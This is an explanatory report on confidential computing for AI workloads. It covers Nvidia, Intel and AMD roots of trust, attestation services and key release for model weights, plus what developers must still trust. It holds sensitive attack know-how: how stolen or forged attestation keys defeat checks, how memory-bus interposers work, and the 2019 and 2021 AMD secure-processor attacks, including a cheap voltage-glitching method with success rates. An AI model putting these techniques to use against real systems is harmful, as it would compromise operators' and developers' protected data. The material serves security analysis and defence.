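# Trusting the chip vendor: Nvidia, AMD and Intel roots of trust and attestation services in confidential AI

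## What confidential computing protects and whom it leaves you trusting

Confidential computing is a way of running software on someone else's computer while keeping the computer's owner from reading or altering it. Encryption protects files on disks and messages on networks, but a processor has to work on unencrypted data, and whoever controls an ordinary machine can read that data from its memory. To prevent this, chip makers build in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel and AMD offer TEEs on their server processors. Nvidia added one to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, with the Hopper generation and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs.

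AI developers who run a model on a rented machine risk having it stolen, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, has copied the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that without protection, the weights, the users' prompts and the generated text all sit unencrypted in the server's memory and on the links between its chips while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid assumed that confidential computing is secure and measured how much it slows a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput when running models and 10–13% when training them, so speed is no longer much of an argument against using confidential computing.

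### Releasing weights to a rented server

When a developer runs its model in another company's data centre, four parties are involved. The developer owns the weights. The operator runs the servers, and "operator" here includes its staff and its management software, especially the hypervisor, which creates and manages virtual machines. The vendor made the processor or the GPU. In practice there are two vendors, because Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs must be paired with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own TEE. A verification service, which the vendor, the developer or a third company may run, checks the evidence that the chips produce.

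The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the decryption key. In the procedure described in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the operator then starts a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. As the VM starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software the VM loads. A small program inside the VM then requests the decryption key from a key server outside it. To get the key, the program has to collect an attestation report from the processor and another from the GPU. Each report is a signed statement by the chip of what it is and what software it started.

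The key server passes the reports to the verification service, which compares the measurements with values the developer has approved. The verification service may hand the hardware-specific part of the check to a vendor's service, such as the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or Intel Trust Authority. If everything matches, the program in the VM receives a token, exchanges it for the key, and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The developer is the relying party, meaning that it checks the reports, or has someone check them, and acts on the result. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version on Dell servers with AMD processors, where products from the security company Fortanix handle the attestation and release the key.

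| Party | On an ordinary rented server | On a confidential server |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Depends on its contract with the operator | Can withhold the key until the evidence checks out |
| Operator | Can read and copy the weights | Can stop the job or refuse to start it, but should not be able to read the weights with software |
| Vendor | Could ship a flawed or malicious chip | Could do that, and could also certify a false machine as genuine |
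| Verification service | Has no role | Could approve a machine that ought to fail |

The developer still has to trust the operator for availability. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can still switch off the server, block the network or refuse to launch the VM.

### Keeping the operator out, and proving it

Isolation keeps the operator out, and attestation proves to a remote developer that the isolation is switched on. The two use different mechanisms and fail in different ways.

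An Intel server isolates confidential VMs with both encryption and access checks. According to Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026), the processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules but leaves it in plain form inside the chip, where access checks must protect it. The hardware marks each line of memory that belongs to a confidential VM, and a hypervisor that tries to read a marked line gets a fixed pattern instead of the contents. Nvidia's GPUs extend this isolation beyond the processor. In confidential mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor and shuts off its debugging port, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Traffic between the GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper system is unencrypted, but the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

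The developer needs both isolation and attestation to protect the weights. Without attestation, the operator could start the VM in ordinary mode, claim it was confidential, and copy the weights as soon as the key arrived. If the isolation were weak, the developer could receive an accurate attestation report and still lose the weights.

Broken isolation exposes whatever runs on the machine under attack, while a stolen attestation key puts at risk every relying party that still accepts it, including developers who never rented the machine it came from. An attestation key is a private key that signs attestation reports or certifies another key that signs them, so a thief can use it to produce convincing reports for a machine that has no isolation.

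The measurement in a genuine attestation report covers the software at launch, so it shows that the approved software started but not whether that software is safe. Nvidia says confidential computing does not address problems such as vulnerable inference code inside the VM or applications that log their users' data.

### What the developer still has to trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the components and people that must work correctly and honestly for a protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the operator's administrators from the developer's TCB, at least for secrecy, and most of what remains belongs to the vendors.

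Developers cannot inspect the circuits of the chips they rent, so they first have to trust that the vendor designed the chips without fatal mistakes or back doors and that the factory built them as designed. During manufacture, the vendor burns secrets into each chip as a pattern of fuses. These secrets and the first code the chip runs form the root of trust, on which every later check depends.

Copies of a processor's secret keys may exist outside the chip. Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) write in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that each processor has two root keys in its fuses and that Intel stores a copy of one, the provisioning root key. Intel uses this copy to derive the processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, and issues a certificate for the PCK. Servers with several processors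 generate a shared root key, but they also send a copy to the registration service that arranges their certificates. Anyone who obtained these copies could therefore certify attestation keys for machines that do not exist. A developer that relies on Intel's attestation must trust both Intel's chips and its storage of these copies.

Nvidia's design also starts from fuses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says that each GPU carries a fused identity key with a matching certificate. The GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, which ties the key to both the chip and the firmware.

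Users also have to trust the code that vendors write and can later replace. This includes boot code, firmware and microcode (the low-level instructions that define how a processor carries out its more complex commands). AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD secure processor, that holds the keys and runs the firmware for confidential VMs. On Intel's chips, a software module running in a special processor mode manages the confidential VMs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU hardware runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, which stops the operator from loading its own. But whoever holds Nvidia's signing key decides what firmware the GPU can run, and a mistake in the code that checks signatures could do as much harm as a stolen key.

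The vendors' online services are the least visible part of the list. Nvidia runs three for attestation, which are NRAS, a service that supplies the expected measurements, and a service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Developers who check the evidence themselves only partly remove this dependence. Intel offers a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs as part of Trust Authority, but acknowledges that the verifier still gets its reference data from Nvidia. If a reference value were false, a bad machine would pass the local check even if the verifier worked correctly.

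Intel also points out that trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE, which manages the secure channel between them. Neither vendor's protection can therefore make up for a failure of the other's. If the processor's protection fails, a sound GPU can't keep the weights safe, because they pass through the processor's confidential VM on their way to the GPU. For this reason, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, has the relying party confirm that the processor, VM and GPUs belong together before releasing any key.

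Besides the chips, users must trust whoever sets the key-release policy and administers the key server. Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats it does not protect against.

### Which attackers the vendors promise to stop

A threat model states which attackers a product is meant to resist. All three vendors count the operator's software among those attackers. *SEV-SNP Overview* (Singh) lists the aims of SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential VM technology, as preventing the hypervisor from reading a guest's data, modifying it, or replaying it (putting back an old copy of memory in place of the current one). Intel claims the same three protections against software attack. These are design aims, and AMD (2020) attaches a notice to its SEV-SNP white paper asking readers to take each description as a goal, not a guarantee.

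Protection is weaker against people with physical access to the machine. Intel's 2026 paper rates protection of confidentiality against physical attack as partial and lists no protection against replay. Integrity is unprotected in the ordinary mode and partly protected in a stronger mode that stores a cryptographic check value with each line of memory. Confidentiality is only partly protected because, under a given key, the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who sees the memory once, for example after pulling out a module, learns little, but watching it over time can reveal repetitions and allow an attacker to build up a dictionary of what each ciphertext stands for.

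The first version of SGX, Intel's older TEE for protecting single programs, resisted physical tampering and replay by keeping a tree of check values over protected memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that the server version dropped the tree because it took up memory and its extra reads slowed programs down, which became a serious problem once customers wanted to protect whole applications. Intel replaced the tree with plain encryption plus checks aimed at software attackers, deliberately accepting weaker physical protection to gain size and speed.

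AMD sets a similar limit. According to Singh, the only physical attacks SEV-SNP protects against are "offline" ones such as cold boot, where an attacker restarts a machine or removes its memory to recover the data left there. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module, to observe encrypted traffic on current servers. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its exclusion of such attacks in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025).

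Nvidia's position is less clear. *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks without qualification, while Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential containers excludes "most" of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in the protection and exclude "sophisticated" ones. In their white paper for Nvidia, they also aim to prevent interposers on the PCIe link and on DDR memory from leaking data or code. Nvidia can support this goal for the PCIe link, which joins the processor and GPU, because its encryption there varies with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it unacceptable for repeated data to produce repeated ciphertext. But Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt the processor's DDR memory, and Intel's encryption does produce repeated ciphertext from repeated data. Neither company promises to stop an interposer, so the white paper's goal for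 DDR memory should carry little weight.

Vendors' promises also often exclude side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or patterns of memory access. AMD classed techniques for tracing the memory accesses of confidential VMs as known and out of scope in *TDXRay*, its response to research on them. Vendors sometimes fix flaws they exclude. Researchers found a way to run their own code on the AMD secure processor, using an attack that needs physical access. AMD released firmware fixes in December 2025 but maintained in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was outside its threat model.

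### When the attacker owns the building

Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model doesn't weaken the developer's protection against adversaries who can't physically reach the servers, such as a criminal who breaks into the operator's network from abroad or an administrator who works remotely. For other adversaries, Nvidia advises keeping the hosts in physically secure data centres.

But the operator, the party that the developer set out not to trust, secures the data centre, hires the guards and decides who may open a server. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what such enclaves are supposed to withstand. His objection goes too far for remote attackers, against whom the vendors' promises still have some value, but it seems right for the operator. Johnson and colleagues describe the pitch that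 operators would like to make to their customers, that they will host the work and the customer need not trust them. An operator can honestly say this about its software, but the customer still has to trust its technicians.

More people also have access than the word "operator" suggests. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who built an interposer for older DDR4 memory named rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as plausible users, along with anyone able to tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

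The problem is most serious when the customer is the operator. Nvidia now promotes confidential computing as a way for AI companies to deploy proprietary models on their customers' premises while keeping exclusive control of the weights. Such a customer has unlimited physical access to the server and could take it apart to try to extract the weights without anyone outside knowing. The vendors' threat models don't include general protection for the developer against this.

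## How Nvidia, Intel and AMD vouch for a rented AI server

Suppose a developer rents a server on which an H100, Nvidia's first GPU with a TEE, is attached to a confidential VM. Before releasing the decryption key for its model's weights, the developer has to check two chains of signatures. One leads from the GPU to a certificate authority at Nvidia, and the other from the processor to one at Intel or AMD. Each link is a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip or company.

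### From the factory to a running GPU

The GPU's chain starts with the identity key in its fuses. Nvidia keeps the public half of this key and destroys its copies of the private half during manufacture, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). Intel, by contrast, keeps a copy of one of each processor's root keys. Outsiders cannot confirm that Nvidia destroys its copies. Even if it does, Nvidia could still fake a GPU by generating and certifying a new key pair.

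When the GPU starts, code in its read-only memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each stage then checks the next. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the boot order from a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver. The Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, boots first. The driver, which runs in the confidential VM, sends it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The GPU System Processor then starts SEC2, which decrypts and verifies data arriving from the VM.

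These signature checks, known as secure boot, don't tell the developer which signed version of the firmware is running, and an old version may have a known flaw. The attestation key helps distinguish versions because it depends on the firmware's measurements and so changes when the firmware changes. Nertney explains that the GPU computes the key deterministically at each full reset, so restarting the GPU doesn't replace a leaked key. Even after a firmware update, someone with the leaked key could still impersonate a GPU running the old version until relying parties stopped accepting that version.

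### The encrypted session

The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a key even if others can read their messages. The exchange follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the secret, with separate keys for commands, for fault reports and for each direction of traffic through the eight copy engines, which move data in bulk. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the Greek security company CENSUS, also reports 44 keys.

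The VM later sends the model weights to the GPU over this session. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the VM encrypts the weights and places them in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also read. The GPU fetches the weights from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory that a firewall blocks the host from accessing. The weights stay unencrypted in that region, which Nertney considers acceptable because the memory is in the same package as the GPU, out of reach of common tools such as interposers.

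In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until software in the VM sets a "ready" flag. Nvidia's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but Nvidia (2025) says in its release notes that users can also set it by hand. CENSUS reports that the GPU's attestation report does not include the flag. The flag prevents users from carelessly starting work before attestation, but it doesn't prove to a remote developer that anyone attested the GPU.

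### The GPU's report and Nvidia's three services

To check the GPU, a verifier sends it a nonce (a random number used once) so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics board).

A chain of five certificates connects this report to Nvidia. It runs from the attestation key up through the identity key, Nvidia's provisioning authority and the GPU model to Nvidia's root. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. The GPU supplies the certificates for these two keys, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead.

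The verifier then checks with Nvidia's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. GPUs depend unusually heavily on this service. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificates expire on December 31, 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to retire a GPU's identity.

Nvidia's RIM service supplies Reference Integrity Manifests, signed files that list the hashes Nvidia expects for each version of the driver's firmware and the VBIOS. The verifier checks the signature on each manifest and compares the measurements in the report with the listed hashes. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

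NRAS does all this checking on Nvidia's own servers and signs a token with the result. According to Nertney, it signs with a key whose certificate lasts only 24 hours, which limits what a thief could do with that key. Two details of Nertney's account should make a relying party cautious:

- Each NRAS server remembers the nonces it has seen in its own memory, so a different server might accept the same evidence again. The relying party should match the nonce itself.
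- NRAS applies a policy after comparing the measurements, and this policy can pass a GPU despite a mismatch that the verifier already knows about.

Relying parties can be stricter than NRAS. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate token fields for the manifests and their certificates, alongside the overall result.

### Using NRAS or checking locally

Nvidia prefers that customers use its attestation service, NRAS, as the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows, and it has some grounds for this. Nertney warns that a local verifier may use stale revocation data or may itself be compromised, and Nvidia says that NRAS runs inside an attested enclave. If the operator controls the machine that runs the local verifier, the result gives the customer no assurance.

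Whoever controls the NRAS signing key could approve any GPU. A developer can avoid having to trust that party by running the verifier on its own trusted machine, but it still needs Nvidia's root certificate, reference measurements and revocation information.

Developers without internet access can save Nvidia's data in advance. Saved reference manifests remain usable because Nvidia does not change the manifest for a given version. Revocation responses can go out of date, however, and a developer who relies on an old one may accept a GPU whose key has since leaked.

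Privacy is a smaller concern. Nvidia says NRAS collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. Local checking does not fully avoid this, because a request to the OCSP service must also identify the certificate being checked.

### Intel's chain

On an Intel server, the confidential VM cannot sign evidence that outsiders can check. CENSUS traced how the evidence gets its signature:

1. The VM obtains a local report from the processor. It contains measurements of the Intel software module that manages confidential VMs, of the VM's first firmware and of what the VM loaded afterwards, plus 64 bytes of the VM's choosing. Only software on the same server can verify this report.
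2. The VM passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the VM in an SGX enclave. The Quoting Enclave checks the report, turns it into a quote and signs the quote with an attestation key derived from the processor's fused secrets.
3. Another Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies the attestation key with the processor's PCK.
4. The developer obtains the PCK's certificate, which leads to Intel's root, from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service. The service also publishes revocation lists and a statement of which firmware versions are up to date.

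Intel meant TDX to move customers from protecting single programs to protecting whole VMs, but TDX quotes still depend on SGX. Anyone who extracts the keys from these two enclaves can forge quotes for TDX machines too.

CENSUS noted that Intel issues the PCK's certificate without a signed request from the processor, because Intel can compute the private key itself. Intel could therefore sign an altered quote that would pass every check. (CENSUS also says only Intel can access this key, which can't be right, since an enclave on the server signs with it.) CENSUS considers such a forgery unlikely and advises developers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying only on a verification service's result. This protects well against a faulty service, but it wouldn't expose a forger who holds the PCK, because the forger could fill in the right measurements.

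### AMD's chain

AMD's chain has fewer parts. The AMD secure processor measures the VM's initial memory at launch. When the VM requests a report, the secure processor signs one with its VCEK, a key it derives from a secret in the chip and its firmware version. The report contains the measurement, the chip's identity, the firmware versions and, as on Intel, 64 bytes supplied by the VM. An intermediate key called the AMD SEV Key certifies the VCEK, and the AMD Root Key certifies the intermediate key. AMD has a separate root and intermediate key for each generation of server processors.

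The relying party can download the VCEK's certificate from AMD's Key Distribution Service by giving the chip's identity and firmware versions, or the operator can save a copy and send it with the report. AMD can issue these certificates for firmware it wrote long after the chip left the factory, so it probably keeps the chip's secret or a value computed from it.

AMD's design needs no signing program on the host, which removes some possible points of failure. But the same small processor helps enforce the isolation and signs the evidence that the isolation is on, so a serious flaw in it can defeat both.

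### Joining the two reports

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU is running the expected firmware, but not who is at the other end of the encrypted session. If the driver runs in an ordinary VM, the hypervisor can read the session keys from memory and decrypt everything sent to the GPU.

Another gap is that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU but not the driver itself, as CENSUS points out. A tampered driver could weaken the session while the GPU still passed attestation. To rule this out, the developer needs the processor's report, which shows that the VM is confidential and which image it started from. The measurement must also cover the driver's files, for instance through dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk against a known hash.

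Intel Trust Authority can handle both reports in one request, which Intel calls composite attestation. Software in the VM collects a quote from the processor and evidence from up to eight GPUs. Trust Authority checks the quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and puts Nvidia's result inside its own signed token. If NRAS is down, Trust Authority returns no token, and the nonce may expire during a long delay.

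Composite attestation does not by itself prove that the processor and GPU are in the same server. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and even allows the GPU to be in a different server. An attacker could therefore submit a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

Composite attestation did not yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so CENSUS linked the Intel and Nvidia reports itself. Its client sent the VM a nonce. The VM created a TLS certificate and put the nonce and the certificate's hash into its Intel quote. After checking the quote, the client connected to the server that held this certificate, so it knew it had reached the attested VM. The VM then attested its GPU and sent Nvidia's token over the same connection, and the client uploaded its workload only after checking the token. The VM chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client relied on the attested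 software to query the right GPU and request a fresh report.

CENSUS also found a bug in Trust Authority during the tests and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises developers to compare the token with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting an online service instead of the hardware.

An attested VM may still give access to the wrong people. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, point out that many operators manage confidential VMs with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, whose administrators can open a command line inside the VM. Their design releases keys only to a particular application, after a module in the VM's operating system has measured it, and disables the tools for dumping its memory. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* takes a simpler approach, with an example VM that has remote login disabled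 and no administrator's command line. The key server releases production keys only after the hash of the VM's image is on record.

Once the processor, the GPU and the image have all passed their checks, the key server releases the key, and the weights can move to the GPU over the encrypted session.

### What follows when a link fails

| Link | A thief gets the private key | The service is down | The vendor signs something false |
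|---|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and attestation keys | The thief can impersonate that GPU until Nvidia revokes its certificate and relying parties check | No effect, because the GPU carries its own certificates | Nvidia could certify a GPU that does not exist |
| RIM | The thief can make altered firmware look expected | Verifiers need saved manifests | Bad firmware passes both NRAS and local checks |
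| OCSP | The thief can make a revoked GPU look valid to anyone whose traffic it can intercept | Verifiers must reject the GPU or risk accepting a revoked one | A revoked GPU keeps passing |
| NRAS | The thief can issue passing tokens without any GPU until the signing certificate expires | Developers who use it get no token | A bad GPU passes, except with developers who check locally |
| Intel's PCK, attestation keys and certification service | The thief can sign quotes for unprotected VMs in that processor's name | Saved certificates still work, but developers cannot check unfamiliar processors | Intel could certify a processor that does not exist, or list flawed firmware as current |
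| Intel Trust Authority | The thief can issue passing tokens for any machine | Developers get no token, but can check quotes themselves | A bad machine passes unless the developer also checks the quote |
| AMD's VCEK and Key Distribution Service | The thief can sign reports for unprotected VMs in that chip's name | Saved certificates still work | AMD could certify a key that is in none of its chips |

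An outage delays the developer but does not expose its weights, as long as the key server refuses to release keys when a check is missing. It affects only VMs that are starting up, because a running VM already has its key. For the same reason, revocation cannot take back a key that a bad machine has already received.

A false reference measurement is not enough for an attack on its own. A genuine GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an attacker would also need bad firmware with Nvidia's signature or a stolen attestation key.

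The certificate authorities' own keys are the most valuable targets, because whoever holds one can certify any number of fake chips. A vendor may have several such keys. According to Nvidia's documentation for its newer switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack, the company keeps a root authority and an intermediate authority centrally, but each manufacturing site has a separate authority that certifies individual trays. If someone stole a site's key, revoking it would also disqualify every genuine tray it had certified.

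### What outsiders could and could not verify

Nvidia publishes overviews of its GPU design but few specifications. To fill in the rest, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* compares Nvidia's patents with the behaviour of an H100 in a server with AMD processors. The researchers modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its traffic with the GPU, and intercepted the calls that its closed parts made to an encryption library. Some basic questions remained open, including which processor handles attestation. Nvidia's patents assign it to SEC2, while a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor. The paper argues that this makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip.

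They tested the GPU's firewall by reading every address in the 16-megabyte window the host normally uses to control the GPU. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the roughly four million reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned a value. This is good evidence that the firewall works broadly as Nvidia describes. But Nvidia does not document what the 1,042 locations do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they are harmless.

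The researchers also examined the data that crosses between the VM and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but much of the surrounding information was not:

- A malicious host could see the headers of the command queue and alter its position markers, which might let it repeat, reorder or drop commands.
- Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal something about their size.
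- When the GPU erased memory, the signals that it had finished were unprotected. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and the researchers could not find out why.

They reported these findings to Nvidia. None exposes the weights, though some could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing or interfere with it.

The researchers could say least about the most important path for model weights, which runs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA's main components are closed-source. The researchers saw it fetch the right encryption keys, but they describe their account of how it protects the data as speculation. Later measurements by Asad and Grunseid provide some evidence that the GPU encrypts bulk data as Nvidia says. While a Blackwell system copied 8.25 GiB of data from the GPU to the VM, they counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine. They did not try to attack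 the system, however.

CENSUS rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave from its published source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, so outsiders can confirm what that program contains. It found no equivalent way to rebuild Intel's module that manages confidential VMs. The quote includes a hash of this module, but in April 2025 a developer could only compare the hash with a value supplied by someone else. Similarly, Google provided a tool to check the measurement of the VM's first firmware but did not publish the firmware's source code.

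### Servers with several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, and Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. In 2023 Nertney described encrypted NVLink transfers for Hopper, but Nvidia later dropped the encryption to improve performance. Its replacement, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. Because this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, anyone who can tap the connections between the GPUs can read what they exchange. Nvidia says attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

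Protected PCIe also lacks key rotation, the regular replacement of encryption keys during a session. Nvidia warns that a sophisticated attacker with physical or administrator access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it. To get new keys, customers have to shut down the VM and start it again.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink at close to full speed, but software support came later. In August 2025 Nvidia allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A customer later confirmed in a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that systems with eight B200 GPUs worked with version 590 of the driver. By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running eight B200s in one confidential VM with NVLink encryption on.

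The next change is to let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two standards, TDISP and IDE, that make this possible over a link that the hardware encrypts. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them all have to support it. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but the notes for Nvidia's version 590 driver still listed only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Direct access should be faster and leave less data exposed in shared memory. However, the VM has to trust the GPU more, because a compromised GPU could then read the VM's private memory.

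Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as a supported platform, and Nvidia has published certificates for switch trays labelled "VR NVL", where "VR" presumably means Vera Rubin. The IBM and Ohio State researchers and CENSUS all worked on H100s with one GPU per VM, so their results are weak evidence of how well the newer multi-GPU systems resist attack.

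## Voltage glitching of AMD's secure processor

In 2021 a group at the Technical University of Berlin got AMD's secure processor to run their own code by briefly lowering its supply voltage while it started up. This let them defeat the isolation of confidential VMs and forge attestation reports. They extracted the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. AMD cannot change that secret after manufacture, so a chip whose secret has been extracted stays compromised whatever firmware it runs.

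AMD had recently redesigned its attestation keys so that it could recover from a stolen key with a firmware update. Two years earlier, members of the same group had shown why the redesign was needed.

### The 2019 attack on AMD's attestation

Before SEV-SNP, AMD offered a simpler confidential VM technology called SEV. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) examined SEV on AMD's first-generation (Zen 1) Epyc server processors. A flaw in the signature-checking code of the secure processor's firmware let the researchers load a modified version of the part that manages confidential VMs. With it, they could read the secure processor's memory, and they extracted the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which was the attestation key at the time, from three chips. They then signed the paper's title with an extracted key so that anyone could check the result against AMD's certificate.

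The attack did not always require physical access to the server, because some motherboards accepted unsigned firmware images through their normal update tools, which an administrator can use remotely.

AMD fixed the flaw, but the chips accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed version. AMD told the researchers that it couldn't update the boot code but could use the fuses to make the chips require firmware signed with a different key. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found that AMD was still using the old key. A new signing key would have kept the flawed firmware off the chips, but neither that nor a firmware update would have invalidated CEKs already stolen, because each chip kept the same CEK for life.

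Buhren and colleagues pointed out that an operator might fake SEV just to save money. Hypervisors often save memory by keeping one copy of data that several VMs have in common, which they can't do when the chip encrypts each VM with its own key. An operator with a stolen CEK could charge extra for SEV, leave it off and fit more VMs onto each server.

Because further firmware flaws seemed likely, the researchers proposed deriving the key from both the chip's secret and the firmware's version number. Fixing a flaw would then give the chip a new key, and customers could refuse the old one. AMD adopted a similar scheme for SEV-SNP, which first appeared on Zen 3 servers, and called the resulting key the VCEK.

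### How AMD ties a key to a firmware version

AMD has published little about how its chips protect the secret behind the VCEK. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert (2021) worked out how the VCEK is derived, using firmware they decrypted with the help of the glitching attack.

The derivation uses SHA-384, a hash function whose output can't feasibly be turned back into its input. Each firmware version has a security number *v* from 0 to 255, and each chip has a starting secret, which its boot code obtains from the fuses. To get the secret for version *v*, the chip hashes the starting secret 255 − *v* times, each time hashing the previous result.

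The chip hashes 252 times for version 3 and 251 times for version 4. Hashing the version 4 secret once more therefore gives the version 3 secret, but someone who has only the version 3 secret would have to reverse a hash to get the version 4 secret.

| Firmware version | Hashes applied to the starting secret | Versions whose secrets a thief could compute from this one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 0 only |
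| 3 | 252 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 251 | 0 to 4 |
| 255 | 0 | All of them |

If an attacker uses a flaw in version 3 to steal its secret, AMD can release version 4 with a fix, and the operator can install it. The attacker can still sign reports as version 3, but developers who require version 4 or higher will reject them. The update therefore repairs the damage, which no update could do with the CEK.

AMD also relies on being able to derive older secrets from newer ones. For compatibility, it lets an operator have a chip with new firmware sign its reports as an older version.

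A real chip repeats this procedure for several components, because the secure processor's main firmware, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have a version number. AMD's format has room for eight version numbers, four of them reserved for future use. The chip hashes the result for each component once more and uses it as the starting point for the next. Even if every version number were zero, the calculation would need only 2,048 hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The chip turns the final result into the VCEK.

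The main firmware is the first component and receives the starting point for all the later ones, so an attacker who takes over version 3 of it can claim any version of the SEV firmware and microcode, including ones that AMD has not released. Buhren and Krachenfels do not count this as a vulnerability, because the report would still show the outdated main firmware. But a developer has to set a minimum version for every component, or the attacker's report could pass.

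### A voltage drop at the right moment

When an AMD server starts, the secure processor runs first, beginning with boot code in read-only memory. The boot code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard. Since the operator can rewrite this flash chip, the boot code hashes the key and compares the hash with a value in its read-only memory. If the two match, it uses the key to check the signature on the main firmware. Everything that runs on the secure processor afterwards depends on this comparison.

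Electronic circuits work reliably only within a certain voltage range. A very short drop below that range, called a glitch, can make a processor skip an instruction or produce a wrong result without stopping it. Most glitches have no effect or crash the processor. The Berlin researchers put their own public key in the flash chip, signed their own firmware with it, and lowered the voltage while the boot code was checking the key. On rare attempts, the boot code accepted the key and ran their firmware as if AMD had signed it.

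The researchers didn't need a bug in AMD's code or any knowledge of how the boot code worked. They targeted a check at the very beginning of start-up partly because, after a failed attempt, their equipment could restart the chip and try again about three seconds later. The equipment consisted mainly of a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12.

An earlier attack, VoltPillager, used a similar method on Intel's SGX, but it disturbed the protected program while it ran. The Berlin group attacked the secure processor instead, which let them reach any confidential VM on the machine, whatever software it contained.

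They succeeded on one server chip from each of the three designs that supported SEV at the time. The results below are for the final settings they found for each chip:

| Processor | Design | Successes and attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 | Zen 1 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Epyc 7272 | Zen 2 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Epyc 72F3 | Zen 3 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% |

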